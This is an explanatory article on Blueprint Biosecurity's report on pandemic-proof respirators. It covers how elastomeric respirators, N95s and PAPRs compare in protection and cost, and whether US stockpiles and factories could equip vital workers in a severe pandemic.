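# Jake Swett and Blueprint Biosecurity's Plan for Pandemic-Proof Protective Equipment

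## What the blueprint is and what it prepares for

*Towards a Theory of Pandemic-Proof PPE* is a report on how to keep a society running through a severe airborne pandemic. Blueprint Biosecurity, a US nonprofit, published it in June 2024 with Gryphon Scientific, a research consultancy that is now part of Deloitte. The personal protective equipment (PPE) it covers is mostly respirators, which are masks or hoods that filter the air the wearer breathes in. Its main finding is that the world's existing producers "cannot produce a sufficient amount of high quality respiratory PPE" to withstand future pandemics, as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Blueprint Biosecurity*.

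In the opening summary, which the course podcast *Biosecurity Fundamentals: Pandemics* reproduces, the two organisations begin with what went wrong during COVID-19: too little capacity to make and distribute equipment, counterfeit and shoddy goods, inadequate stockpiles, and designs that made work harder and often reduced the wearer's protection. They add that nobody had properly worked out what equipment would have to do against the worst feasible pathogen. The document is also called the Next-Gen PPE Blueprint, or simply the blueprint. Longterm Wiki dates it to January 2025 and treats it as a supplement to an earlier work, but Blueprint Biosecurity dates it to June 2024, and later studies cite it as a 2024 work.

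### Jake Swett and his organisation

Jake Swett founded Blueprint Biosecurity in 2023 and directs it. He trained in physics before turning to pandemics. *Jacob Swett (Jake)*, a profile from the research-mentoring programme MATS, lists bachelor's degrees in physics and applied mathematics from Missouri State University, a research post at Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Center, an Oxford doctorate in nanotechnology, and altLabs, a research nonprofit he co-founded.

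At Lockheed Martin, the aerospace company, Swett applied nanotechnology to a desalination membrane. He recalls in Roots of Progress' *Jake Swett* that the membrane worked but was 100 times too expensive to be practical. He also discovered that water problems were often legal and policy problems. Academic research suited him little better, because he thought it lacked the incentives to apply technology to large practical problems, many of them too big for a single laboratory. The problems in the blueprint are somewhat similar, since factories already make most of the equipment it favours and the open questions are largely about who buys it and when.

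During COVID-19, Swett led work on the Apollo Program for Biodefense, a plan from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense to use technology to protect the United States against pandemics. Founders Pledge's *Blueprint Biosecurity*, a charity evaluator's recommendation to donors, reports that the president's science adviser at the time credited the plan as an inspiration for the American Pandemic Preparedness Plan and for a budget request of $88 billion. But Swett writes that little progress followed on the plan's ideas, so he started Blueprint Biosecurity to put them into practice.

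The money came from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, recommended $50,000 for what it then called a new nonprofit, and later another $900,000, according to its *Blueprint Biosecurity General Support* (2024). Founders Pledge added $84,000 for a workshop in Singapore, where several East and Southeast Asian countries were to discuss the blueprint's proposals. Founders Pledge therefore funds some of the work of an organisation it praises. At least one of the research groups that cite the blueprint also has ties to Blueprint Biosecurity. Aman Patel, whom the Federation of American Scientists' website lists as Blueprint Biosecurity's deputy director for PPE, co-wrote an early version of the main outside study of respirator supply.

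Besides respirators, Blueprint Biosecurity works on far-UVC, a short-wave ultraviolet light that can inactivate germs in occupied rooms, and on glycol vapours, common additives in consumer goods that may disinfect air. More recently, it issued *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection*, a call for research proposals on early warning, to find ways to detect new pathogens without knowing in advance what to look for. Victoria Slaughter leads the PPE programme, and she, rather than Swett, has made the organisation's fullest case for reusable respirators. In a case study for the National Safety Council, a US workplace-safety body, she advises employers to hold reserves for their critical staff before a pandemic begins, because shortages and price spikes are likely to recur.

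Swett's own talks and essays are mostly about far-UVC. For example, in his long conversation with the writer Patrick McKenzie, *Killing viruses with light, with Jacob Swett*, he argues that the sanitary revolution cleaned up water but not air, and that lamps, filters and ventilation could now clean the air too. He has said much less about respirators. His Roots of Progress page describes the PPE programme only briefly, as an effort to understand what keeps critical workers from having reusable respirators. Masks come up once in the first part of the McKenzie interview, to illustrate why people have trouble telling whether far-UVC works: someone wears a mask, takes it off, falls ill later and concludes that the mask failed. One of Founders Pledge's own reasons for funding the organisation, which should not be attributed to Swett, is that AI and progress in the life sciences may soon let malicious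 actors engineer worse pathogens.

### The planning scenario

Gryphon Scientific held a workshop on next-generation protective equipment in 2023, the year before publication. Christian Ruhl, who leads research on global catastrophic risks at Founders Pledge, attended it, according to Founders Pledge's *Two recent grants supporting next-gen PPE policy advocacy*. The analysis starts with how bad a hypothetical disease could be, then covers how much protection a worker would need, which products offer that much, how many workers need them, and whether anyone could supply that many.

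The disease is as transmissible as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza. Epidemiologists measure transmissibility by the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. COVID-19's reproduction number was about a fifth of that for measles, according to *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025), the outside study of supply mentioned above, from the research group ALLFED and the Oxford Biosecurity Group. The 1918 influenza is an apt measure of harm for a report about workers because it killed unusually many young adults.

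This choice matters because ordinary disposable masks might be enough against a milder disease, and much of the shortage would then disappear. Founders Pledge defends planning for the worst by arguing that outbreaks follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the worst pandemic does more damage than several average ones combined. Equipment that works in the worst case will also work in milder ones, but that doesn't settle how much anyone should pay for the extra protection. Mulhall and colleagues go further and warn against treating the scenario as an upper bound.

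The likelihood of such a disease is unclear. Swett told McKenzie that the base rate for pandemics is about 3% a year, which compounds to roughly 46% over 20 years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, a policy memo that uses the blueprint's figures, puts the chance of future pandemics at 4% to 11% or more over the same period. Both estimates can be right only if they count different events, and the memo's range presumably covers only rarer and worse ones. Neither figure is the probability of a disease that spreads like measles and has the death rate of the 1918 flu.

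### Vital workers, inside hospitals and out

Blueprint Biosecurity and Gryphon Scientific begin with vital workers, a broader group than the doctors and nurses with whom plans for protective equipment have usually begun. They define vital workers as people "necessary for the basic functioning of society" who "likely cannot complete their work from home". To identify these workers, the two organisations went through the job categories in critical infrastructure one at a time. They counted everyone in agriculture and healthcare as vital, along with about two-fifths of the people in industry, services and the armed forces.

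Hospitals depend on electricity, water and deliveries, and the workers who provide these need food. A plan that protected only clinicians could leave them working without power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, critical infrastructure workers often died at higher rates than the general public in 2020, partly because they lacked respirators. Society kept functioning, but COVID-19 was far less contagious than the disease in the scenario.

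Mulhall and colleagues use the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016 as an example of a disease that frightens people away from work. Rice yields in Liberia fell by 12% nationally and by up to 25% in the worst-affected districts, largely because people feared infection. Few Liberians caught Ebola compared with the numbers who later caught COVID-19, but its high death rate was enough to keep workers out of the fields. The parallel with a modern food industry is loose, since Liberian rice farming relies heavily on manual labour. It does suggest that workers need to feel safe enough in a respirator to go to work, and a good laboratory result shows only that the respirator filters the air.

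### Why respirators come first

Mulhall and colleagues expect workers facing the disease in the scenario to need goggles and protective suits as well as respirators. They count only respirators, because the blueprint identified larger supply problems for respirators than for equipment that covers the skin and eyes.

*The Four Pillars*, an essay on countering catastrophic biological risks, starts from the observation that any pathogen must physically enter a body before it can do harm. This supports a more general argument for physical barriers at the point of entry, which work whether or not anyone has identified the pathogen, whereas developing a vaccine generally requires identifying it first. Respirators therefore matter most in the first months of a pandemic, which is when they ran short in 2020. *Innovating Respirators*, a preprint on the lessons of that year, describes how professionals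 and laypeople worked out ways to decontaminate single-use respirators and sewed cloth masks at home.

### Three respirators and how to measure them

The N95 is a disposable respirator worn over the nose and mouth. US rules require its material to stop at least 95% of test particles, and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) tests and approves each model.

An elastomeric respirator is a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. Half-masks cover the nose and mouth, while other models cover the whole face. Painters and factory workers have worn these respirators for decades.

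A powered air-purifying respirator (PAPR) uses a fan to draw in surrounding air, force it through filters and deliver it to a mask, helmet or hood (Gryphon Scientific, *Supplemental Information*, 2024). The Federation of American Scientists suggests PAPRs for workers who cannot wear a half-mask for religious reasons or because of an assistive device, but notes that they are loud and cost much more.

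The common measure for all of these is the protection factor, the concentration of particles outside the respirator divided by the concentration inside. A factor of 10 means that a tenth of the particles get in, and a factor of 100 means that 1% do. The factor depends on the respirator's seal as well as its filter. With a perfect seal, a filter that stops 95% of particles would give a factor of 20. If 5% of each breath leaks in around the edge, the share of particles reaching the wearer rises from 5% to nearly 10%, and the factor drops to about 10.

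A fit test checks whether a particular respirator seals to a particular person's face. Someone who passes with one model may fail with another. Regulators also publish an assigned protection factor for each class of respirator, which Gryphon Scientific defines as the protection to expect in a workplace where the employer runs a continuing and effective respiratory programme. A warehouse that hands out masks on the first morning of an emergency, with no testing or training, can't assume its workers will get that level of protection.

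Protection factors describe only the air the wearer breathes in. Filtering the air the wearer breathes out, called source control, protects everyone else in the room. Many older elastomeric respirators release exhaled breath unfiltered, which is a drawback when contagious people may feel well. The Federation of American Scientists points to newer models that filter in both directions.

A little arithmetic shows why a very contagious disease calls for a high protection factor. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an unprotected worker runs a 5% risk of infection on every shift, and that the risk falls in proportion to the particles inhaled. With a protection factor *F*, the chance of infection over 60 shifts, or about three working months, is

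1 − (1 − 0.05/*F*)⁶⁰

With no respirator (*F* = 1), the worker has a 95% chance of infection. A factor of 10 lowers it to 26%, and a factor of 100 to 3%. Protection that is ample for one visit to a risky room can be too little for someone who goes back every day, and it becomes inadequate sooner when the risk per shift is higher.

Blueprint Biosecurity and Gryphon Scientific therefore match protection to the workplace. People who work outdoors or alone may be safe enough in N95s, according to *Developing back-up plans to protect vital sectors in catastrophic pandemics*, the early version by Mulhall, Ozbek, Patel and colleagues. Everyone else would need an elastomeric respirator, a PAPR or some newer design. The two organisations call this group of products pandemic-proof.

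## Whether reusable respirators protect workers better than disposable N95s

The blueprint ranks elastomeric half-masks above N95s, but US workplace rules rate them equally. *Assigned Protection Factors for the Revised Respiratory Protection Standard* (2009), a guide for employers from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), gives both a protection factor of 10. Advocates of elastomerics commonly cite factors above 100. Both figures are based on measurements, but they measure different things.

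### How the same mask can rate 10 and 100

N95 is a grade of filter, not a kind of mask. Another grade, P100, stops 99.97% of test particles. Some disposables use P100 material, and an elastomeric can carry N95 filters, as the US National Academies explained in a 2019 study of elastomerics in health care. A comparison of "an elastomeric" with "an N95" may therefore reflect a difference between filters rather than between kinds of mask.

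According to the eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations, a fit factor typically estimates the same outside-to-inside ratio for one person in one mask. To pass a fit test that uses instruments, a half-mask wearer needs a fit factor of at least 100, whether the mask is disposable or elastomeric. A fit factor of 100 therefore shows that the wearer got a good seal during that test, but does not by itself distinguish the two types of mask.

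With its factor of 10, OSHA aims at the protection that nearly every trained and fit-tested worker gets on the job. As OSHA's *Assigned Protection Factors* (2006) explains, the agency pooled 1,339 measurements from 16 workplace studies, which sampled the air inside and outside the masks of people doing jobs such as welding, smelting and asbestos removal. The geometric mean, an average that keeps a few huge readings from dominating, was 307. But the readings varied enormously, with a geometric standard deviation of 7.1. Their logarithms roughly followed a bell curve, so about 95% of readings should lie above

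307 / 7.1^1.645 ≈ 12

which leaves a small margin over 10. A typical reading of 300 and an assigned factor of 10 can therefore describe the same masks. Planners who buy for millions of strangers have good reason to look at the low end, since an average hides the workers whose masks leak.

OSHA's data show no advantage for elastomerics at that low end. The 5th percentile was 18.1 for disposables and 12.0 for elastomerics, and 1.6% of readings for disposables fell below 10, against 4.5% for elastomerics. The comparison is rough because the two groups of readings came largely from different studies and workplaces, and results can differ widely even between studies of disposables. In one by Colton, all but one of 23 readings were below 40, while in a later one by Colton and Bidwell at a lead-battery plant, all 143 were 58 or higher. The respirator maker 3M supplied the later set, but leaving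 it out raises the share of readings for disposables below 10 only to 1.9%, so it doesn't explain why elastomerics did no better.

Some specialists think that even a protection factor of 10 is too high. Nicas (2024), in *A critique of Occupational Safety and Health Administration's halfmask respirator*, argues that OSHA failed to account properly for variation between wearers and between wearings, in effect counted some data twice, and ignored both the particles that settle in the wearer's airways and the effect of particle size on leakage. In 2004 Nicas and Neuhaus had proposed a stricter standard, a factor that 95% of workers exceed 95% of the time. OSHA declined to use it because few studies had measured the same person repeatedly. It also rejected the complaint about particle size because researchers had found 10-micron dust particles inside masks. If Nicas is right, reusable and disposable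 half-masks both protect some workers less than their rating implies.

### Filters and seals

A NIOSH laboratory made the clearest like-for-like comparison. He, Vo and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Simulated Workplace Protection Factors*, asked 25 people to wear eight half-masks on each of three visits. Everyone had passed a fit test in every model. In a chamber filled with fine salt particles, they breathed deeply, turned their heads, bent over and made scooping motions with an empty bucket, while instruments counted particles inside and outside the mask. The geometric mean protection factors below are for particles of 10 to 100 nanometres, with two models in each cell.

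| Half-mask | With N95 filters | With P100 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable | 110 and 114 | 4,571 and 9,420 |
| Elastomeric | 108 and 358 | 11,046 and 12,605 |

With N95 filters, one elastomeric protected about three times as well as the disposables, and the other protected no better. P100 models of either kind gave roughly 35 to 100 times the protection of their N95 equivalents. So most of the advantage that advocates credit to elastomerics seems to come from the P100 filters they can use.

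The facepiece did affect the lowest readings. Between 14% and 21% of readings for the disposable N95s fell below 50. For the elastomeric respirators with N95 filters, 95% of readings were above 41 for the weaker model and above 111 for the stronger. He and colleagues warn that laboratory conditions may overstate protection, and they expect lower protection factors during heavier work.

Their volunteers had also passed a fit test, and many workers in an emergency would not have. He and colleagues cite an earlier study by Coffey and others, in which the leakiest 5% of N95 wearers let in a third or more of the outside particles, a protection factor of 3 at best. Among people who had passed a fit test, the leakiest 5% let in 4% or more, a factor of 25 at best. *Elastomeric respirators are safer and more sustainable alternatives to disposable N95 masks* cites evidence that nearly half of health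 workers who pass a fit test fail when they repeat it three months later. It also cites studies in which elastomerics sealed better than disposables with the same grade of filter.

In *Effectiveness of Elastomeric Half-Mask Respirators vs N95 Filtering Facepiece Respirators*, Barros, Sifri and colleagues (2021) tested how well the two types of respirator stay sealed during physical exertion. Health workers at the University of Virginia did chest compressions on a mannequin for up to two minutes in air containing a bitter mist. None of the 36 people in elastomerics tasted the mist, but 18 of the 64 in N95s did, half of them within 69 seconds.

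The researchers did not assign masks at random, and participants knew which mask they were wearing when they reported the taste. The hospital was also reusing each N95 up to six times, so some may have deteriorated. The results may therefore understate how well new N95s perform, but many people would be wearing reused ones in a shortage. The hospital gave elastomerics to staff whom no available N95 fitted and whose faces were presumably harder to fit, which put the elastomerics at a disadvantage.

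Based on these measurements, elastomerics probably hold their seal better than N95s during hard work, and they give the wearer much cleaner air if the filters are P100. None of the experiments counted infections, so they don't establish the Federation of American Scientists' broader claim that elastomerics are better than N95s at protecting workers from infection.

### What a higher factor buys

A simple model turns a protection factor *F* into a probability of infection:

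1 − exp(−*D*/*F*)

Here *D* is the dose an unprotected worker would inhale in a shift, in units chosen so that a dose of 1 infects 63% of people. The risks below assume that *D* is 5 and that doses add up from shift to shift. This workplace is far more dangerous than the one in the earlier illustration, since an unprotected worker would almost certainly catch the disease on the first day.

| Protection factor | One shift | 20 shifts |
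|---|---|---|
| 1 (no respirator) | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 1.0% |

Raising the protection factor from 10 to 100 greatly reduces the risk of illness from one shift, but over a working month most of the workforce would still fall ill unless ventilation or distance also lowered the dose.

The table's figures apply only if workers never take their masks off. If a worker with a factor of 100 removes the mask for 5% of the shift, or 24 minutes in eight hours, while still in contaminated air, the average factor for the shift drops to about 17 and the risk that day rises from 4.9% to 26%. For a worker with a factor of 10, the same break lowers the average only to about 7. The better respirator's tenfold advantage falls to less than threefold, so a mask that people can tolerate wearing continuously may protect them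 better than a tighter one they keep lifting to talk or drink. OSHA's factor does not account for this because the agency excluded studies that counted time spent without the mask.

Some advocates of stockpiling propose lowering the monthly risk by having everyone wear a respirator. If an infected worker's mask releases 1% of the particles they exhale, and a colleague's mask lets in 1% of those, the colleague inhales one particle in 10,000. The risk over 20 shifts then falls to about 1%. The reductions multiply only if both masks work and the infected worker's mask filters exhaled air. If that mask has an unfiltered exhalation valve, the combined protection factor may be little better than the 100 that the colleague's mask provides alone.

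An ordinary fit test also doesn't establish the outward protection factor, because it measures leakage into the mask. Breathing out raises the pressure inside and can force air out past the edges. If the outward factor were only 10, the combined factor would be 1,000 and the monthly risk nearly 10%. That would still be much lower than the risk to one protected worker among unprotected colleagues.

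### Cost per worker

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that an N95 costs about $1 and a reusable elastomeric respirator costs $20 to $40. An employer who would otherwise hand out a new N95 every shift breaks even after 20 to 40 shifts, not counting filters and cleaning. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) recommended that the US government buy an initial 200,000 reusable respirators for about $10 million, or about $50 each. At that price, the employer would break even after about 50 shifts.

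More generally, if an elastomeric costs *E* to buy and *c* per shift to run, and an N95 costs *p* and lasts *k* shifts, the break-even point in shifts is

*E* / (*p*/*k* − *c*)

Reusing N95s quickly narrows the cost gap. If each N95 lasts six shifts, it costs about 17 cents a shift, and an elastomeric takes 120 to 240 shifts to pay for itself, even with no running costs. If a hospital instead discards N95s after every patient, and a worker sees ten patients a shift, an elastomeric pays for itself in two to four shifts. *Healthcare Workers' Experiences and Views of Using Surgical Masks and Respirators* cites a US study in which elastomerics had the lower purchase cost within one day of patient care.

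Filters are probably a modest expense where the air is fairly clean. Victoria Slaughter of Blueprint Biosecurity writes in the National Safety Council case study that filters often last for months. Labour could cost more. If each N95 replaced requires three minutes of paid cleaning at $20 an hour, the cleaning costs $1, as much as the N95, and the elastomeric respirator never pays for itself. The National Academies listed staff time for training, cleaning and maintenance among the biggest unknown costs, and found that the few existing comparisons had left out training and cleaning.

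The Federation of American Scientists estimates that employers would spend around $3 a year per critical employee, about the cost of a $30 reusable mask spread over ten years in storage. That leaves little money for replacement filters and none for training. The case for reusable respirators is much stronger in a shortage. If N95s rose to $5 each, a reusable respirator would break even after four to eight shifts, and some employers might be unable to buy N95s at all.

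### What wearers have to put up with

The fullest list of practical problems comes from health care. The National Academies' committee knew of only a few US health facilities that relied mainly on elastomerics. It concluded that the masks could be viable for both daily use and emergencies if hospitals first dealt with training, cleaning and storage. It also called for new designs. An electricity worker who keeps their own mask would face fewer of these problems than a nurse who moves between patients.

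Exhalation valves, which let out unfiltered breath, are the problem with reusable respirators that manufacturers have come closest to solving. Surgeons who wear a valved elastomeric over a sterile field have to put a surgical mask on top of it, and a loose mask leaks at the sides. In *Reusable Respirators for Healthcare Use*, Fernando, Portnoff and Haas describe newer designs that address this problem. The models the Federation of American Scientists has in mind, which filter air in both directions, include the Comfort-Air Nx and the ElastoMaskPro, both already on sale. Buyers still have to check which design they are getting, because the two-wearer argument would not apply to a stockpile of older valved masks.

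Disinfection is harder to judge. The National Academies thought that agreeing on standard cleaning procedures might be the largest hurdle. According to the Federation of American Scientists, initial NIOSH results show that users can safely disinfect elastomerics between uses, but busy staff still have to do the cleaning. *Examining the Roles of Training, Fit Testing, and Safety Climate*, a study of newer source-control models in 32 health settings, notes that wearers need extra training on how and when to clean their masks, between patients and between shifts, which creates logistical barriers that disposables do not.

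The rubber facepiece of a reusable respirator muffles the wearer's voice. A few models have a speaking diaphragm, a thin disc that transmits sound. In *HALO CleanSpace PAPR evaluation*, Ng, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested word recognition through a half-face powered respirator, but they had only eight hospital volunteers, too few to predict how well workers could communicate in a noisy control room or warehouse.

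On comfort, the Federation of American Scientists reports that workers prefer reusable respirators to N95s in risky environments. This is encouraging for a deadly pandemic, but priorities may differ between a nurse entering an infectious patient's room and a driver in the tenth hour of a shift. A US government working group drew up 28 criteria for better health-care respirators, ten of which concerned comfort, including heat, moisture, facial pressure and resistance to breathing. *A tolerability assessment of new respiratory protective devices* describes a randomised trial in 2014 and 2015 that compared four prototypes with two common N95s during simulated care in a real hospital room. Such trials can rank designs but can't show whether people will keep wearing them through months of work.

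Both kinds of half-mask need a fit test, so switching to elastomerics does not remove that burden, but it may help some people who have no good option now. The Canadian Society of Otolaryngology, in a position paper on sinus and skull-base surgery during COVID-19, reported that at least 10% to 15% of health workers cannot get a suitable fit from the available N95s. The Virginia hospital gave elastomerics to such staff. The Federation of American Scientists hopes that future designs will make fit testing unnecessary. Occupational Health & Safety (2026), a trade magazine, warns that wearers could miss a chance of early treatment if a proposed federal change drops medical checks.

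Beards break the seal of both N95s and elastomeric respirators. Workers whose religion forbids shaving, or whose head covering gets in the way of the straps, need another kind of protection.

### PAPRs and the next generation

A loose-fitting PAPR suits many of these workers because its fan supplies more than enough clean air to a hood that does not have to seal against the skin. It needs no fit test. *Aerosol-generating otolaryngology procedures and the need for enhanced PPE*, a literature review, notes that this also helps people who fail fit tests, and puts the price at about $1,400. The same money buys 35 to 70 elastomerics at $20 to $40 each. PAPRs also need charged batteries, and fan noise makes conversation harder.

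OSHA assigns loose-fitting PAPRs a protection factor of 25, compared with 10 for half-masks and 50 for full-face elastomerics. After a complaint that PAPRs were not providing the factor of 1,000 that regulators expected, Myers and Peach of NIOSH tested tight-fitting models on workers bagging silica. Their results, published in 1983, showed factors of 16 to 215, and NIOSH later lowered its ratings. *Powered Air Purifying Respirators (PAPRs) for Protection from Respirable Dust*, a review of their use in mines, cites a Japanese workplace study that found factors of 16 to 993, with an average of 117. Loose hoods also release exhaled air unfiltered. PAPRs make sense for the minority who cannot wear a half-mask, but they are a poor choice as standard equipment for tens of millions of people.

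The preprint *Innovating Respirators* calls for stockpiles of a reusable respirator that is durable, affordable, comfortable and easy to use, with high protection and a universal fit, and says that only prototypes exist. The evidence on leakage suggests that a next-generation respirator should reduce particle concentrations by a factor of at least 100 for nearly all wearers, including those who haven't been fit-tested, both when they inhale and when they exhale. It would also have to let people talk normally, withstand quick cleaning and cost about as much as today's elastomeric respirators.

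Some of the newest research addresses other needs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has backed a dye that releases a reactive form of oxygen under light and inactivates many viruses and bacteria. The company Singletto and its partners have built it into lightweight protective gear. A self-disinfecting surface could make reuse easier, but it would not stop air from leaking in around the edge of the mask. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Personal Protective Equipment for Influenza A(H5N1) in High-Risk Farm Settings* (2026), Coburn described possible fabrics and respirators that would sense changing conditions and adjust their pore size.

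## How many respirators are needed and whether they could be made in time

The number of respirators a country would need depends mostly on how much of its economy it tries to keep open. Mulhall and colleagues estimated the number for the United States by applying the blueprint's share for each job category to the American workforce.

| Sector | Workers (millions) | Share counted as vital | Vital workers (millions) |
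|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 11 | 100% | 11.0 |
| Healthcare | 17 | 100% | 17.0 |
| Industry, excluding food | 22 | 39.1% | 8.6 |
| Services, excluding food | 18 | 38.4% | 6.9 |
| Armed forces | 2.86 | 40% | 1.1 |

The total is about 45 million, or 82% of the 55 million people whom executive orders classed as essential during COVID-19. Mulhall and colleagues also calculated a bare minimum of 14 million, assuming that restaurants and shops would close and drivers would deliver food to people's homes. This minimum includes half of energy and telecommunications workers, a fifth of transport and warehousing workers, and a fifth of health workers, since they assumed hospitals would postpone everything that wasn't urgent. Their 2024 version had a minimum of 10 million because it left out health workers and emergency services.

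The two counts differ by 31 million workers, nearly 14 million of them in health care, so whether to include routine medicine matters more than any other single choice. Gryphon Scientific took the broad view and recommended a US stockpile of 58 million elastomerics, enough for 150 days with an allowance for loss and damage, according to *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024), a report on a meeting at Johns Hopkins.

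### The simulation of supply and demand

Mulhall and colleagues then compared need with supply over the first three months of a pandemic. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain input from a plausible range and records the spread of results. They assumed that there are about 27 million vital workers and that 70% to 100% of them need one or two elastomeric respirators or PAPRs each. The results below are in millions of respirators, with 90% intervals in brackets.

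| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for all vital workers | 29 (11–64) | 33 (16–65) |
| In national, military and hospital stockpiles | 0.86 (0.52–1.4) | 1.5 (0.86–2.7) |
| Stockpiles plus inventories and private workplaces | 6.6 (3.7–11) | 7.1 (4.2–12) |

The stockpile total nearly doubled between versions because in 2025 the researchers dropped their limits on how much existing equipment could be released, not because anyone had bought more respirators. In 2024 they had assumed that hospitals would release at most half of their elastomerics and 30% of their PAPRs, and that the armed forces could spare at most half of the gas masks they had issued.

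Some inputs come from records, such as the 1.7 million gas masks issued to the US military, but many are guesses. The researchers assumed that federal stocks were between half and twice the number they could trace, that manufacturers and retailers held 30 to 80 days of sales, and that hospitals with elastomerics had stored 50% to 100% of what they would need. The estimate for the largest source of supply, about 4.8 million elastomerics in private workplaces, combines a survey published in 2005 with a guess that each user has one to four. Some of those users are presumably vital workers who would need to keep theirs. The 90% intervals therefore describe the researchers' own uncertainty and are only as good as their guesses. The 2024 version put the chance of meeting the need at 0.000004%, which is far more precise than these inputs allow, and the 2025 version omits that figure.

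The shortage itself is a more reliable finding, because even the low estimate of need (16 million) is above the high estimate of supply (12 million). But the country would need only 9.8 million respirators if just the minimum of 14 million people went to work, 30% of them were safe enough in N95s and nobody needed a spare. The high estimate of supply would cover that, but officials would have to find most of the respirators in private workplaces and get them to other people within weeks.

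The people who make protective equipment, and those who supply them with power, communications and deliveries, would need about 270,000 respirators. National stockpiles hold an estimated 440,000, so the government could protect these workers first, and the equipment they make could protect everyone else later.

This margin is thin. Most of the 270,000 respirators would go to energy workers, and the researchers guessed that 1% to 10% of the energy workforce would be needed. They also started from 250,000 telecommunications workers, although their count of vital workers implies 3.2 million, presumably because it covers a broader category. Using the larger number would add roughly 150,000 people who need respirators and use up most or all of the surplus.

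The national figure also includes about 279,000 elastomerics presumed left from a federal purchase of 375,000 in 2021. Filters typically last five years in storage, so the filters for these respirators would have expired in 2026 unless someone has replaced them.

### Eleven shifts of N95s

The federal government has far more disposable respirators. The Strategic National Stockpile held about 540 million N95s in 2022, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If 50 million essential workers each used one per shift, the stockpile would run out after 10.8 shifts (540 / 50). The table shows how many shifts the same stock would cover with fewer workers, or if each worker wore an N95 for six shifts.

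| Workers | New N95 every shift | Each N95 worn for six shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 39 | 231 |
| 27 million | 20 | 120 |
| 50 million | 11 | 65 |

Reuse could make the stock last for months, but most indoor workers would need better protection than an N95 in the blueprint's scenario.

In 2022 the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the agency that runs the stockpile, reported in *Personal Protective Equipment & Durable Medical Equipment* that federal, state and local governments together held more than a year's supply of N95s. This and the Federation of American Scientists' statement can both be true if ASPR measured supply against ordinary use at the time and the Federation measured it against a mask a day for every essential worker.

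There seems to be no newer public count. ASPR's *Inventory Overview* lists protective equipment among the stockpile's contents without quantities. Christie's *Strategic National Stockpile Overview*, a stockpile official's slides from March 2026, values the whole inventory at about $11.6 billion but doesn't count respirators either. N95s bought in 2020 and 2021 have now reached the end of a typical five-year shelf life, so the usable stock may be well below 540 million. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024) surveyed all 62 state, local and territorial health departments that receive federal preparedness funding and found that they had struggled during COVID-19 and the mpox outbreak to understand what the stockpile held.

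### Why factories could not catch up

Supplying 33 million elastomerics in three months would require roughly 40 times the normal rate of production. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that Americans normally spend $500 million a year on N95s and between a sixth and a third as much on elastomerics, which sell for $25 to $50 each. The midpoints imply sales of about 3.3 million elastomerics a year, while the target would take 11 million a month. These numbers come partly from commercial market reports and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but a twentyfold increase would be nearly as difficult. Production of disposables would also have to rise about 40 times, since 50 million workers would use 50 million N95s a day and pre-COVID production was about 1.3 million a day.

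Increasing the supply of disposable respirators can take months, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies* (2025). An industry participant at the Johns Hopkins meeting said a manufacturer has to buy machines and raw materials, hire people, check quality, get approvals and distribute the product. Dente, whose company Dentec makes elastomerics, told a National Academies workshop that it was hard to find and train staff during the pandemic, and that surge orders disrupted deliveries to regular customers. Companies that already had federal approval had an easier time, and another speaker at a National Academies session said the strict respirator standard had helped some of them expand.

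Most respirators come from China and the United States, so other countries would compete for exports that both governments might want to keep. American companies also make many of their N95s abroad. Daniel Bring writes in rebuilding.tech's *Reviving the Medical Industrial Base* that China's share of US imports of protective and durable medical equipment rose above 50% at the peak of the pandemic, up more than 20 percentage points from 2019. Buying from unfamiliar producers is also risky. When US officials tested more than 780 imported respirators that lacked NIOSH approval, about 60% fell short of American standards.

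Factories would also compete for materials. ASPR identified synthetic fibre, used in N95s, as a target for more domestic production, and reported signs of a silicone shortage in 2022. Switching to reusable elastomeric respirators would reduce demand for filter material but not end it, since they all need filters. Some also have facepieces made of silicone.

A severe pandemic would also keep factory workers at home. The Federation of American Scientists cites a federal plan that projects absence rates of up to 40%. At that rate, each remaining worker would have to produce two-thirds more to keep output level. Factories that make elastomerics can at least equip their own staff. Converting other plants may be riskier. According to the 2024 version by Mulhall and colleagues, textile finishing mills recorded 36.6 viral infections per 10,000 full-time workers in 2020, compared with 7.9 in plants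 making surgical supplies.

Manufacturers have reason to be wary of expanding for an emergency. Watney (2022) recounts in *Masks via Mail* that during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the US mask maker Prestige Ameritech spent more than $1 million on equipment and hired 150 people. Demand had dropped by the time the new lines were ready, and the company nearly went bankrupt. Dente said that after COVID-19, many companies were still paying for buildings they no longer needed. Many federally funded factory projects stalled when the emergency money ran out.

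### Storing respirators or reserving factories

A government can buy respirators in advance or pay manufacturers to keep spare machines and staff ready, an arrangement called warm-base capacity. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that employers could buy an option on future production. This "virtual" cache would take up no space and never expire, but the Federation warns that workers might be exposed before their respirators arrived, especially if the pandemic disrupted transport.

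Warm-base capacity suits disposable respirators better than reusable elastomeric ones. Workers using N95s need new ones for as long as the pandemic lasts, so a factory that takes three months to expand is still useful afterwards. Elastomerics are needed almost all at once, at the start. A plant that could make 11 million a month would meet that demand in three months and then make little besides filters and spare parts, so few companies would want to build one. It makes more sense to produce elastomerics slowly before a pandemic and store them.

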